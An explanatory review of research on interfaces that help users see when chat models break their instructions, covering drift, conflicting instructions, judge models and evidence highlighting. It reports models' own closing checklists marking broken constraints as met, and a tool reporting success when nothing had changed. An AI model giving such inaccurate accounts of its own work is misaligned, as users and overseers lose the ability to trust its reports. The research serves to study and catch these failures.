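# Interfaces that help people see when a language model is not following their instructions

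## How models fail to follow instructions, and why users miss it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to text. People give them instructions in ordinary language, such as "keep it under 300 words", "write for a twelve-year-old" or "leave out the prices". An assistant can fail to follow one of these instructions and still return a fluent reply that looks complete, so the user finds out only by reading closely. Researchers in human-computer interaction have built chat interfaces that help users check. Some use colour to mark the words in a reply that did or did not follow an instruction, some compare phrases across several replies, and some draw a timeline of the whole conversation.

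An *instruction* is anything the user has asked the model to do or avoid that should still hold. Researchers who test models mostly call it a constraint. A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply. A *violation* is a reply's failure to follow an instruction, by ignoring it, contradicting it or applying it only in part. *Drift* is a gradual move away from earlier instructions or behaviour over many turns.

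An ordinary program can check some instructions, such as a word limit. For others, such as tone, researchers use a *judge model*, a language model prompted to decide whether another model's reply follows an instruction. Judge models are noisy. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave the same replies to three judge models. Any two reached the same decision on 94–96% of items, but each judge passed about nine items in ten, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect).

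### An article for two bosses

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a chat interface that tracks a user's requests, includes a writing task that shows how quickly instructions accumulate. A writer for an online blogging company must use a chat assistant to produce one five-paragraph article of tips for a weekend trip. The writer's two bosses each have three demands, and the article must satisfy both bosses as far as possible.

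| | The creative boss | The pragmatic boss |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Informal and conversational | Formal and technical |
| Persuasion | Storytelling and emotional appeal | Research and evidence |
| Imagery | Rich imagery, creative metaphors | Facts over figurative language |

The instructions in each row conflict, at least partly. Professional copy editors confirmed to Coscia and colleagues that writers often face such conflicts. The article has to be a compromise, and whether a particular compromise breaks an instruction is partly the writer's call. A draft written wholly for the creative boss would also read well, so the writer could miss that it neglects the conflicting instructions.

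### Five ways to break an instruction

Suppose the destination is Lisbon. The model may *ignore* an instruction, such as by writing a warm story about riding the trams without including any research. It may also *contradict* one, such as by opening with a comparison of the city to a faded love letter when the pragmatic boss wants facts over figurative language. The difference matters for display design because an interface can point to the words that contradict an instruction, but not to words that are missing.

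A model can also follow an instruction in *only part of the text*, writing two formal paragraphs and then three chatty ones. A reader who checks only the opening will miss the change. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for long dialogues, includes a more serious example. In a task about pet safety, the model Grok 4.5 took account of the user's cat and treated lilies as toxic, then recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats.

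Sometimes the model follows an instruction at first and *forgets it after some turns*. The first Lisbon draft cites visitor statistics, but after several rounds of edits to the storytelling, the statistics are gone. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark that simulates long conversations using instructions taken from real conversations, shows accuracy falling as the conversation lengthens, even with a single instruction. Accuracy falls much more when the user adds several instructions over time. It is less clear how soon the decline starts. Xu and colleagues found no decline in conversations of four to ten user messages, where models followed instructions from the opening message as often as those from the last one. They point out that SEQUOR's conversations run to 50 turns. Writing sessions with a chat assistant often stay within ten turns, so forgetting is probably not the first cause to suspect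 there.

A model can also get stuck on one instruction. A writer asks for more imagery, gets it, and says that is enough, yet every later draft adds more metaphors. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar failure. In one of its tasks, the user is working out the cost of four bags, suggests two instead, and then decides to stay with four, so the right answer has not changed. Across 414 tasks and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, mean accuracy was 55.4% when the conversation ran without interruption and 47.4% when the user had proposed a change and rejected it. Roughly half of that drop also appeared when the user added two neutral clarifications instead, so some of it comes from the extra conversation alone. But the new errors often contained the rejected content, which suggests that models mistake something the user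 mentioned for something the user wants.

### How often models fail

Xu and colleagues scored 14 models on the last reply of each conversation, and the results depended heavily on the type of instruction. When tasks had one to three format instructions that a program could check, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed all of them in 48.4% of tasks, and the average across models was 25.1%. Few people give many of these instructions, such as placing a keyword at an exact word position. When the instructions covered such things as persona or scope and were graded by judge models, the models satisfied 90.6% of individual items. The two bosses' demands look much more like this second type. But each task had 6.8 items on average, and models satisfied every item in 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks, depending on the model. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so these percentages will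 have changed, but the gap between the rates for single items and whole tasks is likely to last longer.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) measured how compliance falls as instructions accumulate. Each prompt asked for a short text and added between 1 and 12 instructions from a pool of 36 types. One sample prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word over eight letters, and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Vasileva filtered out impossible combinations and tested 15 models, for 369,753 checks in all. Programs did all the checking, so a judge model's mistakes could not affect the results.

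With *k* instructions in the prompt, the average chance of satisfying any given one was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{k-1}$$

Each added instruction cut the rate to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted this curve on prompts with up to eight instructions, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points. At eight instructions, models still satisfied each one about 41% of the time, but they satisfied all eight in 5.7% of cases. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% chance of following every instruction at seven instructions, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

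Failures on different instructions were nearly independent, so the chance of following all of them was roughly the product of the chances of following each one, which falls quickly as instructions are added. (41% to the eighth power is less than 0.1%, so the 5.7% presumably comes mostly from the stronger models and the easier combinations.) Telling the model to plan first did not change the threshold. Having it check and revise its own answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the threshold by only one or two instructions.

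Vasileva's instructions are harsher than any in the two-boss task, and the prompts are single messages, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But the pattern does seem to carry over. Xu and colleagues found that, in the half of their benchmark marked by a judge, models satisfied every item in 75.7% of tasks with one to three items and in 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20, although the rate at which they satisfied individual items barely changed.

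### Restating an instruction while breaking it

A user's own follow-up requests can also push earlier instructions aside. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, built a benchmark called DriftBench to study this. Each run starts from a research brief with five to eight hard constraints and a few banned moves, and the model has to write a research proposal within them. Kruthof compared four conditions:

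- a single reply;
- six turns in which the user says little more than "Continue";
- six turns of pressure, with requests such as "Make it more novel";
- the same pressure, with two pauses at which the model goes back over the brief.

Seven models worked through 38 briefs. The published data hold 2,146 runs, of which Kruthof analyses 2,116 after removing strays from an abandoned pilot.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof also asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the brief. The last of these restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, but the proposals still departed from the brief. Kruthof's main measure is the share of pressure runs in which the model restates the constraints correctly while a judge model finds at least one of them stretched or broken. This share ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge,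 and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as judge. Quoting a single range of 8% to 99% would mix two judges of different severity.

Most of these failures are mild. The Opus judge scored 91.1% of the flagged runs one step below full marks, which means the model stretched a constraint but did not plainly break it. Human raters were stricter. Of the 486 constraints that both marked, people flagged 61 and the judge flagged 26. People found an outright violation in 7.7% of the single-reply runs they rated and in 36.6% of the pressure runs. These two percentages are perhaps the most useful figures in the paper, although they come from only 109 runs.

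The failures also come early. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models, had stretched or broken a constraint in 42.1% of runs after the first turn and 78.9% after the second. Going back over the brief helped some models and had no effect on others.

Kruthof's prompts asked each model to end with a checklist of the constraints and whether the proposal met them. Among five commercial models, the judge found 282 departures from a constraint. The model's own checklist mentioned the constraint in 229 of those cases and marked it as met in 223. It never marked one as broken, so a user relying on the checklist would not have learned of any of the departures.

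Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, found something similar on formal reasoning problems with four open-weight models. After the models received structured feedback, 98–100% of the remaining errors were answers that silently broke an earlier commitment while the system's record of commitments stayed consistent. Kawada calls this forgetting, but that may be the wrong word, at least over six turns, because the models Kruthof tested could restate the instruction when asked.

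### Why people miss it

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) studied how people check an AI's work. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users, who described accepting plausible output without evaluating it, sometimes without realizing they were doing so. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent, a model that edits the program directly. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect: it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Everyone knew from the introduction that the checks covered only basic functionality.

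Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of those 43 cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who had fixed the defect were hardly more confident. Time spent was a much better indicator of whether they had resolved the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on the others. Skill in Python helped participants resolve defects, but experience with AI agents did not.

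Carelessness explains little of this, since participants did some checking beyond the compulsory step in 65 of the 71 tasks. But in 23 the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its code. One defect made a billing function ignore refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A person has to have the refund requirement in mind to think of that test. In five tasks, the participant produced evidence that exposed the defect and looked at it, but did not see what it meant.

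A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence at best.

The figure of 43 in 71 is not a general miss rate, because the researchers planted these defects and the share that participants resolved ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Participants also didn't check an article against a style brief. Most people find prose easier to read than Python, which should help, but prose comes with no automatic checks. Kruthof observes that faulty code can fail a test, whereas a plan that overruns its budget just looks finished.

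### What follow-up messages reveal

There is less evidence from ordinary use. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 college students reported on their ChatGPT conversations for two weeks. Each report combined the transcript with the student's purpose, a note on how the conversation went and a satisfaction score. Across the 194 usable conversations, satisfaction averaged 4.19 out of 5, but 23.1% did not achieve what the student wanted. The failure rate was 30.0% for conversations with follow-up prompts and 12.0% for those with a single exchange.

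Failure itself makes conversations longer, because a student who gets a bad first reply writes again instead of stopping. Ojewale and colleagues interpret the link between follow-ups and failure this way, as a sign of difficulty. Hard tasks may also raise both rates. For example, coding conversations had the highest follow-up rate (80.0%) and one of the highest failure rates (32.0%). Long conversations may do some harm too, as the clarification result from Chen and colleagues suggests. But we can't separate these causes using the student reports, so we shouldn't conclude from them that following up makes things worse.

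Corrections also tend to come in runs. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) estimated that a user's message in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations had a 12% chance of correcting or rephrasing an earlier request. After one such message, the chance that the user's next message would do the same rose to 30%, so the first correction evidently often fails. (These percentages match MonitrLLM's by coincidence.)

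The students chose which conversations to report, and the failures include factual errors and refusals as well as broken instructions. More importantly, the researchers counted a failure only when the student's note or rating indicated one. If the Lisbon article lost its research and the writer never noticed, the researchers would have counted the conversation as a success.

A display meant to catch such cases needs to list what the user asked for and update the list when the user drops or replaces something, because people check for the requirements they have in mind. It also needs to show whether the reply met each requirement, without relying on the model's own closing checklist. Finally, it needs to mark the relevant words in the reply, so that the writer can read the sentence and decide whether the pragmatic boss would accept it.

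## Listing the instructions and judging each reply

A display can only warn about instructions on its list. OnGoal, by Coscia and colleagues, builds the list during the conversation, so the user doesn't have to write it out. It uses three GPT-4o prompts, one to infer instructions from the user's latest message, one to merge them into the existing list, and one to evaluate the reply against the updated list. These calls are separate from the chat, so the model that judges a reply can differ from the one that wrote it.

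### Infer, merge, evaluate

Suppose the writer begins the Lisbon article by asking for five paragraphs in a conversational style, with plenty of detail about the trams. The *infer* prompt requires GPT-4o to copy verbatim every clause that is a question, request, offer or suggestion, and to summarize in one sentence how to address each one. GPT-4o should find three requests here.

These four categories include some things that aren't standing instructions. One of the paper's examples of a goal is "Why did you include a dog in the story?", which the model can answer once and rightly ignore in every later reply. The categories can also miss instructions phrased as statements. GPT-4o may leave "My boss hates metaphors" off the list, even though the writer means it as an instruction.

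The *merge* prompt gives GPT-4o the old list and the new one, with three rules for joining them:

| Operation | When it applies | In the Lisbon chat |
|---|---|---|
| Combine | The new instruction is similar to an old one | "Make it chattier" joins "keep it conversational" |
| Replace | The new instruction contradicts an old one | "Make it shorter" replaces "add detail about the trams" |
| Keep | The instruction is unique | "Write five paragraphs" stays as it is |

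The replacement in the middle row is correct if the writer has changed their mind about the trams. But the writer may want to keep all the tram times and cut words elsewhere. GPT-4o has little information for deciding between the two, because the merge prompt contains only the two lists, not the conversation. If it guesses wrong, the tram instruction drops off the list and OnGoal stops checking it. The next draft could then lose every tram time and still get a full row of green marks. Unlike a wrong verdict, a wrong merge leaves no mark for the writer to dispute.

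Wrongly combining two instructions does less damage but is harder to spot. If GPT-4o turns the two requests into "keep it short but detailed about the trams", a short draft that doesn't mention trams follows half of the combined instruction, which still gets a single verdict.

The *evaluate* prompt gives GPT-4o the reply and one instruction at a time. GPT-4o labels the reply as confirming, contradicting or ignoring the instruction, explains why in one sentence, and quotes the clauses that support the label. For the pragmatic boss's "prefer facts over figurative language", it might return *contradicted*, explain that the opening compares the city to a love letter, and quote the comparison.

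The prompt doesn't define the three verdicts, and none of them means "partly". A draft with two formal paragraphs and three chatty ones could plausibly get any of them. An "ignore" verdict confused one study participant because "the part that was relevant to me was still satisfied". OnGoal also applies every instruction to the whole reply, so it has no good way to handle a request about only the second paragraph.

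Coscia and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of these steps against expert labels, but participants rated the evaluate step as less accurate than the infer step.

### Lock, complete and restore

Users can correct the list. They can *lock* an instruction so that GPT-4o can't merge it, mark it *complete* so that OnGoal stops evaluating it, or *restore* one that an earlier merge absorbed. They can also add their own instructions and switch off any of the three steps.

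The two-boss task shows why locking matters. "Use formal and technical language" contradicts "use non-formal, conversational language", so if the writer typed the bosses' demands in separate messages, the replace rule could delete one boss's demand in favour of the other's. This couldn't happen in the study because Coscia and colleagues loaded all six demands in advance and locked them. They also disabled the lock, complete and restore controls for participants, so we don't know whether people would use these controls or notice a bad merge in time to undo it.

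Marking an instruction complete works for a one-off request, but it is risky when the instruction should keep applying. Suppose the writer marks "build credibility through research" as complete once the draft includes the visitor statistics. If a later edit removes them, OnGoal won't warn the writer, because it has stopped checking that instruction. Restoring helps only a user who has noticed that something is missing.

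### When instructions conflict

None of these controls shows the writer when two instructions conflict, and the chat model's replies usually don't mention the conflict either.

For *ConInstruct* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues took 100 detailed instructions for tasks such as emails, stories and articles, and added constraints that directly contradicted existing ones. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators revised any conflict that was open to interpretation. When the researchers asked models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, two of the better ones, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had F1 scores of 87.3% and 91.5%. F1 penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms.

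When the researchers asked the models to carry out the instruction instead, most did so without mentioning any conflict. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o produced replies that didn't mention them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged them in 45%, usually with a request for clarification and sometimes by choosing a resolution and stating it. Claude models flagged conflicts more often as the number of conflicts grew, but users probably need the warning most when there is a single hidden conflict.

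Telling the model to look out for conflicts can also make it ask needless questions. With such a prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification in 96% of cases with one conflict, up from 1%, but it also asked for clarification for 40% of the instructions that had no conflict. Of the four models tested this way, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best balance between catching conflicts and avoiding needless questions, and it still asked needlessly 22% of the time.

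These models are old now, and few real conflicts are as obvious as being told to write both five sentences and ten. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the example of the two bosses. They gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing personas with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller, and no rule for choosing between them. The models called the personas incompatible in 72% of direct checks but in only 22% of their replies to tasks. Another 36% of replies mentioned some tension, and 42% gave no sign of a problem.

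Of the replies written under two personas, 45% took one side. Another 30% looked like compromises, but over a third of those leaned towards one persona. One pair, a quantitative persona and a plain-speaking one, resembles the bosses' disagreement about evidence. For that pair, almost no replies sided wholly with the quantitative persona, while 22% sided with the plain-speaking one and 45% of the compromises leaned towards it. A count of digits, which needs no judge model, supported this finding. The replies contained far fewer numbers than those written under the quantitative persona alone. If larger models behave similarly, the pragmatic boss's demand for research is the one most likely to be neglected.

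When the prompt named the two personas separately, more replies dealt with each in turn, and when it blended their traits, more replies took one side. He et al. found that the later of two conflicting constraints was more likely to be followed, whereas Lee et al. found that order had only a small effect.

OnGoal's evaluate step is useful here because it judges each instruction separately, so it can show that a draft satisfies one boss and contradicts the other even when the chat model doesn't mention it. But it can't show that no draft could fully satisfy both, because it never compares the two instructions. Coscia and colleagues suggest conflict alerts as a future addition. Models detect conflicts well when asked, so a fourth prompt that checks the list itself would probably catch most of the obvious ones.

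### When the user takes something back

Users also withdraw requests, and models often fail to keep up. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure this. They took tasks with automatic graders, including programming, arithmetic and database queries, and spread each one over a conversation in which a simulated user keeps changing the requirements. If *G* is the set of requirements in force, the user can change it in three ways:

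$$\text{Add}(g):\ G \cup \{g\} \qquad \text{Delete}(g):\ G \setminus \{g\} \qquad \text{Replace}(g, g'):\ (G \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$$

The grader checks the answer against the final set of requirements. The researchers included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each attempted 125 tasks. When the final requirements came in a single message, they got full marks on 58–64% of the tasks. In the conversations with the most changes of mind, they got full marks on 18–26%.

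A conversation's length can lower a model's score by itself, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control with one model, Qwen3.5-122B. Its mean score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in a long conversation where the user changed nothing, and 0.469 in an equally long one where the user kept making changes. Length therefore explains little of the drop.

They then tried giving the model an up-to-date list of the active requirements. A second model, the tracker, rewrote the list after each user message, and the system inserted it into the conversation before the answering model replied. In conversations with a moderate number of changes, this raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467. With a perfect list, the score was 0.549, still far below the single-message result. The old requests were still in the conversation, and the model apparently still made errors because of them or made other mistakes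 in piecing the task together.

An ordinary recap of the conversation did about as well as the structured list with the same computing budget, so the list format may not be what helps. With a very small tracker (2 billion parameters), the score fell to 0.156, which suggests that a bad list is worse than none. That score comes from a separate run, but the full system's score differed by only about 0.04 between the two runs, so the drop is probably real.

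IntentFlux also exposes a gap in OnGoal's merge rules, which let GPT-4o combine, replace or keep instructions but not delete them. Suppose the writer has asked for more metaphors and now says not to worry about them. The closest GPT-4o can come to deleting "include metaphors" is to replace it with something like "metaphors are not needed". It might then mark a draft as contradicting the list because it contains a metaphor, even though the writer no longer cares either way. The writer can fix this by marking the instruction complete, but has to notice the problem first.

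Zhang and colleagues tested whether a list of instructions helps a model. A person who can see the list might catch an outdated entry that a model would follow, but the study had no human users and did not test this.

### A checklist the user edits first

OnGoal infers its list while the user is chatting, whereas CoPrompter (Joshi, Shahid and colleagues, 2024) has the user approve a list before any judging starts. CoPrompter was designed for prompt engineers, who write prompts that a product will use many times. In a survey of 28 prompt engineers, most said they had to make more than ten attempts and read more than 40 replies to reach a prompt that worked.

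The user first pastes in their requirements. GPT-4o splits these into single instructions and turns each one into a question with an expected answer. For example, a request that a finance article end with three takeaways offering actionable advice becomes two questions, about whether there is a list of three and whether the advice is actionable. The expected answer may be yes, no, a number or a range, such as 200 to 300 words.

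The user can edit, delete or add questions. CoPrompter also marks the ones it classifies as subjective and offers possible readings with examples. For example, a "concise summary" might mean two or three lines to one person and ten to fifteen to another. OnGoal's infer step has nothing comparable, so it would list "make it concise" and leave the interpretation to the judge.

The user then chooses how many replies to generate, and CoPrompter scores each reply on each question as 1 if the answer matches the expected one and 0 if it doesn't. Scoring many replies rather than one shows whether a failure was bad luck or happens most of the time. In one of the paper's examples, only 30% of the generated articles contained the required keywords.

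The overall score needs careful reading. It is the share of questions that *every* reply passed:

$$\text{overall score} = \frac{\text{questions passed by all replies}}{\text{all questions}} \times 100\%$$

If ten replies are judged on ten questions and each reply fails a different question, every question shows 90% but the overall score is zero. The score also doesn't reflect how important each question is. One participant pointed out that 9 out of 11 means little if the two failures are the ones that matter.

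Joshi and colleagues evaluated CoPrompter with eight prompt engineers from an IT company, in sessions of 75 to 90 minutes. Each participant wrote 12 to 20 instructions for an article on a topic of their choice, then used CoPrompter to test and improve a prompt. Participants gave it an average of 81.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey on which typical software scores about 68.

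Reading their requirements as separate questions made participants notice what they had left out. One realized that the article should end with a poem and added a question about it. Another decided to check for emoticons after seeing the replies. A third had asked whether the article engaged photographers of all ages, and changed the question to whether it showed how the app was relevant to older photographers and what would attract younger ones. These participants were finding out what they wanted while they checked the model's work, which suggests that a fixed list of questions made at the start would soon be out of date.

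Participants disagreed with some of the scores, though they said the written reasons helped them see why. The study can't show whether they caught more violations than they would have by hand, because it had no comparison group and relied on participants' accounts of how they normally work. The claim that CoPrompter significantly improves on manual methods is therefore based on the opinions of eight people.

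### What code can decide and what needs a judge

CoPrompter uses an ordinary program to count words and sentences, and GPT-4o for questions that a program can't answer. Some checks use both. For example, to check a limit on the length of the conclusion, GPT-4o finds the conclusion and a program counts its words.

Other systems divide the work similarly. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), a model sorts the instructions, then writes a small program to check some and a yes-or-no question for a judge model to check others. *VerIF* (2025) tested this division by comparing how accurately code and a judge model identified which of two replies better followed an instruction. Code was more accurate for length and keywords, and the judge model was more accurate for style and content.

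The Lisbon article shows where the limits fall:

| Instruction | What code can decide | What a judge model can assess | What remains for the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 300 words | The exact count | Whether the cuts removed something important | Whether 310 would do |
| Never say "hidden gem" | Whether the phrase appears | Whether "secret treasure" is the same cliché | Whether that matters |
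| Build credibility through research | Whether there are figures or links | Whether they support the argument | Whether the sources are good enough |
| Include rich imagery | Very little | Whether there is imagery, and how much | Whether the creative boss will like it |

A check written in code gives the same result every time, but someone has to define it precisely. A program can't check "keep it brief" until the user or a model turns it into a number. If a model picks the wrong number, the result will look exact but won't reflect what the user wanted, which is a good reason to show the user the rule as well as the result.

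How easy an instruction is to check doesn't show how important it is. *U-Define* (2026), a planning tool, uses formal verification for hard constraints, which a plan must meet, and a language model for soft preferences. Writing instructions often don't fit this division. A word limit may be a rough preference that code can check perfectly, while "don't make our competitors look bad" may be essential and need a judge. An interface that treats every countable instruction as essential will repeatedly warn users about minor problems.

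How well a judge model handles the remaining instructions depends heavily on the task. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with two human experts on 250 replies. Agreement between the judge and the experts was 0.82, against 0.94 between the two experts. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, three judge models agreed strongly with people on narrow questions such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions overall, because that meant tracking every action through a long log. A chat interface that judges one reply at a time avoids some of this difficulty, but for an instruction like "keep the tone consistent with the earlier drafts", the judge still has to read those drafts.

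*SEQUOR* provides some of the most useful error rates, because it separates the two kinds of mistake. For each of 500 constraints, models wrote one reply that followed it and one that deliberately broke it, and four candidate judges assessed both. The judges caught 98.1–98.8% of the violations but wrongly failed 8.9–15.1% of the replies that complied. The conditions were favourable, partly because deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than a gradual slide in tone. The researchers had also removed subjective constraints, such as a request for a creative response, because judges disagreed about them. Most of the two bosses' demands would probably have been removed for the same reason.

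### A display that reported success when nothing had happened

Kruthof's results are evidence against replacing the judge with the chat model's reports on its own work, though doing so would take less computation. The models' closing checklists never marked a constraint as broken. A study of a music tool shows that an interface can badly mislead people when it presents such reports as measurements.

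Cameron and Blackwell (2026), in *Structural and Representational Agency in LLM-Driven Timbre Generation and Interpolation*, examined a tool they had built for designing synthesizer sounds. The user describes a sound in words, a language model chooses the synthesizer settings, and the user blends the resulting sounds on a canvas. A readout shows the current blend's values for seven qualities, such as brightness and roughness. The model predicts these values from the user's description, though they look like measurements of the audio.

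Unlike tone in prose, these qualities have an accepted measure, so Cameron and Blackwell could check the display by generating the audio and measuring it. The displayed position was off by about three times the width of the whole region the user could reach. Replacing the model's predictions with measurements of the individual sounds roughly halved the error. The remaining error came from the blending, because mixing the settings of two sounds doesn't produce a sound halfway between them.

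They also tested 36 follow-up instructions, such as "make it brighter", and 27 of them produced no perceptible change. The stronger of two models changed the sound in 9 of 18 trials, 8 of them in the right direction. With the weaker model, the tool couldn't read the model's output, so it used the current position as its target and reported success because it was already there.

No users took part, so the study doesn't show that anyone was misled. But the same fault could occur in a chat display. OnGoal prompts GPT-4o to answer in a fixed data format, and models sometimes get the format wrong. In SEQUOR's tests, up to 0.5% of the verdicts on some sets of replies were unreadable. An interface that treats a missing verdict as "no problem found" would show green for an instruction it never checked. It should show "not checked" instead.

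Cameron and Blackwell's main advice is "Measure, do not ask". This is easy to follow for a word limit, but there is nothing to measure for tone, and a judge model's verdict is still only one model's assessment of another's text. Using a separate judge helps, especially one from a different model family. Lee and colleagues chose such a judge to reduce the risk of it favouring its own kind of writing. Cameron and Blackwell also suggest running the same input several times to see how much the result varies by itself. This is useful for judge models too, because a change of verdict after an edit doesn't mean much if the verdict also changes when the draft stays the same.

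### How many warnings are right

Even a fairly good judge can produce mostly false warnings. Take a hypothetical case in which OnGoal checks six instructions in each of five replies, or 30 checks in all. The judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of the cases where the reply complied. The share of flags that are right depends on how often the chat model breaks instructions:

| Checks that are violations | Violations | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
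|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 67% |
| 10% | 3 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 47% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.85 | 30% |

(The fractions are averages over many such conversations.) If *p* is the share of checks that are violations, the last column is

$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

The judge is equally good in every row, and only the chat model improves. As violations become rarer, the judge has more compliant replies to flag by mistake and fewer real violations to find. Better chat models can therefore make warnings less trustworthy unless the judges also improve. The middle row may be close to how current models handle ordinary instructions, since the judges used by Xu and colleagues marked about 9% of individual items as failed.

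As violations become rarer, users have more reason to trust an unflagged check and more reason to doubt a flag. About 5% of unflagged checks miss a violation when the violation rate is 20%, but only about 1% do when it is 5%.

Catching more violations barely increases the share of a judge's flags that are correct. The judge that SEQUOR used for its main results caught 98.8% of violations but wrongly failed 11.5% of compliant replies. If 5% of checks involved violations, only 31% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false flags helps much more. If the hypothetical judge wrongly flagged about 2% of compliant cases instead of 10%, two-thirds of its flags would be correct, even if it still missed a fifth of violations.

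A false-flag rate of 10% may be optimistic outside tidy tests. *PROBE* (2026), a study of AI agents that must follow written policies, compared a judge model with two human annotators on 207 cases. The annotators found violations in 20% of the cases, while the judge flagged 77%. The judge missed only 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about one flag in four was right. At the same violation rate, two in three of the hypothetical judge's flags would be right. In an audit for *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), the researchers found no clear violations. The automatic checker had flagged replies because it applied strict standards for things like conciseness and formatting.

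Judges can also be too lenient. Kruthof's judge flagged far fewer constraints than human raters did. Designers therefore need to test their own judge on the kinds of instruction their users give, rather than rely on an error rate from another study. The test set has to include plenty of compliant replies, because false alarms can only occur on those.

The interface should also show the two kinds of check differently. A failed word count is almost certainly a real failure, so the interface can reasonably interrupt the writer to report it. A doubtful verdict on tone is better shown as a small mark that the writer can open or ignore.

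## Highlighting the evidence inside a reply

OnGoal shows its verdicts as a row of small marks below each reply, one for each instruction on the list. Green means confirmed, red means contradicted and yellow means ignored. Clicking a mark opens a panel with the judge's explanation and highlights the *evidence span*, the words the judge quoted as grounds for its verdict, in the mark's colour inside the reply. Coscia and colleagues also put marks under the user's own messages, and clicking one highlights the phrase that the instruction came from.

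Suppose a draft of the Lisbon article gets five green marks and a red one for "prefer facts over figurative language". The writer clicks the red mark, and the sentence comparing the city to a faded love letter turns red. The writer can then decide in a few seconds whether the pragmatic boss would accept that sentence. Without the mark, the writer would have to check all five paragraphs against six demands.

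Red marks caught people's attention in a study by Coscia and colleagues, which compared ten people using OnGoal with ten using a plain chat interface. One OnGoal user said, "It was more surprising to see red." But some users mistakenly thought the highlights showed where the chat model had focused its attention. The highlighted words come from the judge, which reads the reply only after it is finished. A label such as "words behind this verdict" might prevent the confusion.

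### How much to mark, and when

OnGoal's design reflects four choices that anyone building such a display has to make:

| Choice | One option | The alternative | OnGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to mark | Every verdict | Only problems | Every verdict |
| How much text to highlight | Single words | Phrases or sentences | Phrases |
| How to show the verdict | Colour | A number | Colour |
| When to show it | Always | When the user asks | Marks always, highlights on a click |

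Marking only problems keeps the page uncluttered, but readers can't tell whether the judge approved an unmarked paragraph or never checked it. Highlighting single words can pinpoint a banned phrase but works poorly for tone, because a sentence can be chatty without containing any one chatty word.

The last choice matters more for instructions than for facts. A factual claim is usually either supported or not, so each phrase needs only one colour. The love-letter sentence needs two, because it satisfies the creative boss's request for metaphors but goes against the pragmatic boss's request for facts. With six instructions on the list, permanent highlights would soon overlap. Showing one instruction's highlights at a time, as OnGoal does below each reply, avoids this.

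*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these options for showing whether an answer was factually accurate. The researchers ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. In the first, participants saw a question about which films Beyoncé had starred in, a source text they were told to treat as true, and an answer that was about half wrong. They saw the answer first without markup and then in six designs. Three designs marked whole phrases and three marked single terms. In each set, one design coloured everything on a scale from red to green, one coloured only the parts that scored below a threshold, and one added a number to every part. The second experiment used a medical question and a workplace question.

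Participants rated how easy each design made it to determine the answer's accuracy, from 1 to 7:

| Design | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No markup | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Phrases, all coloured | 4.74 (higher) | 5.03 |
| Phrases, only doubtful ones coloured | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Phrases with numbers | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Terms, all coloured | 4.72 (higher) | 4.23 (lower) |
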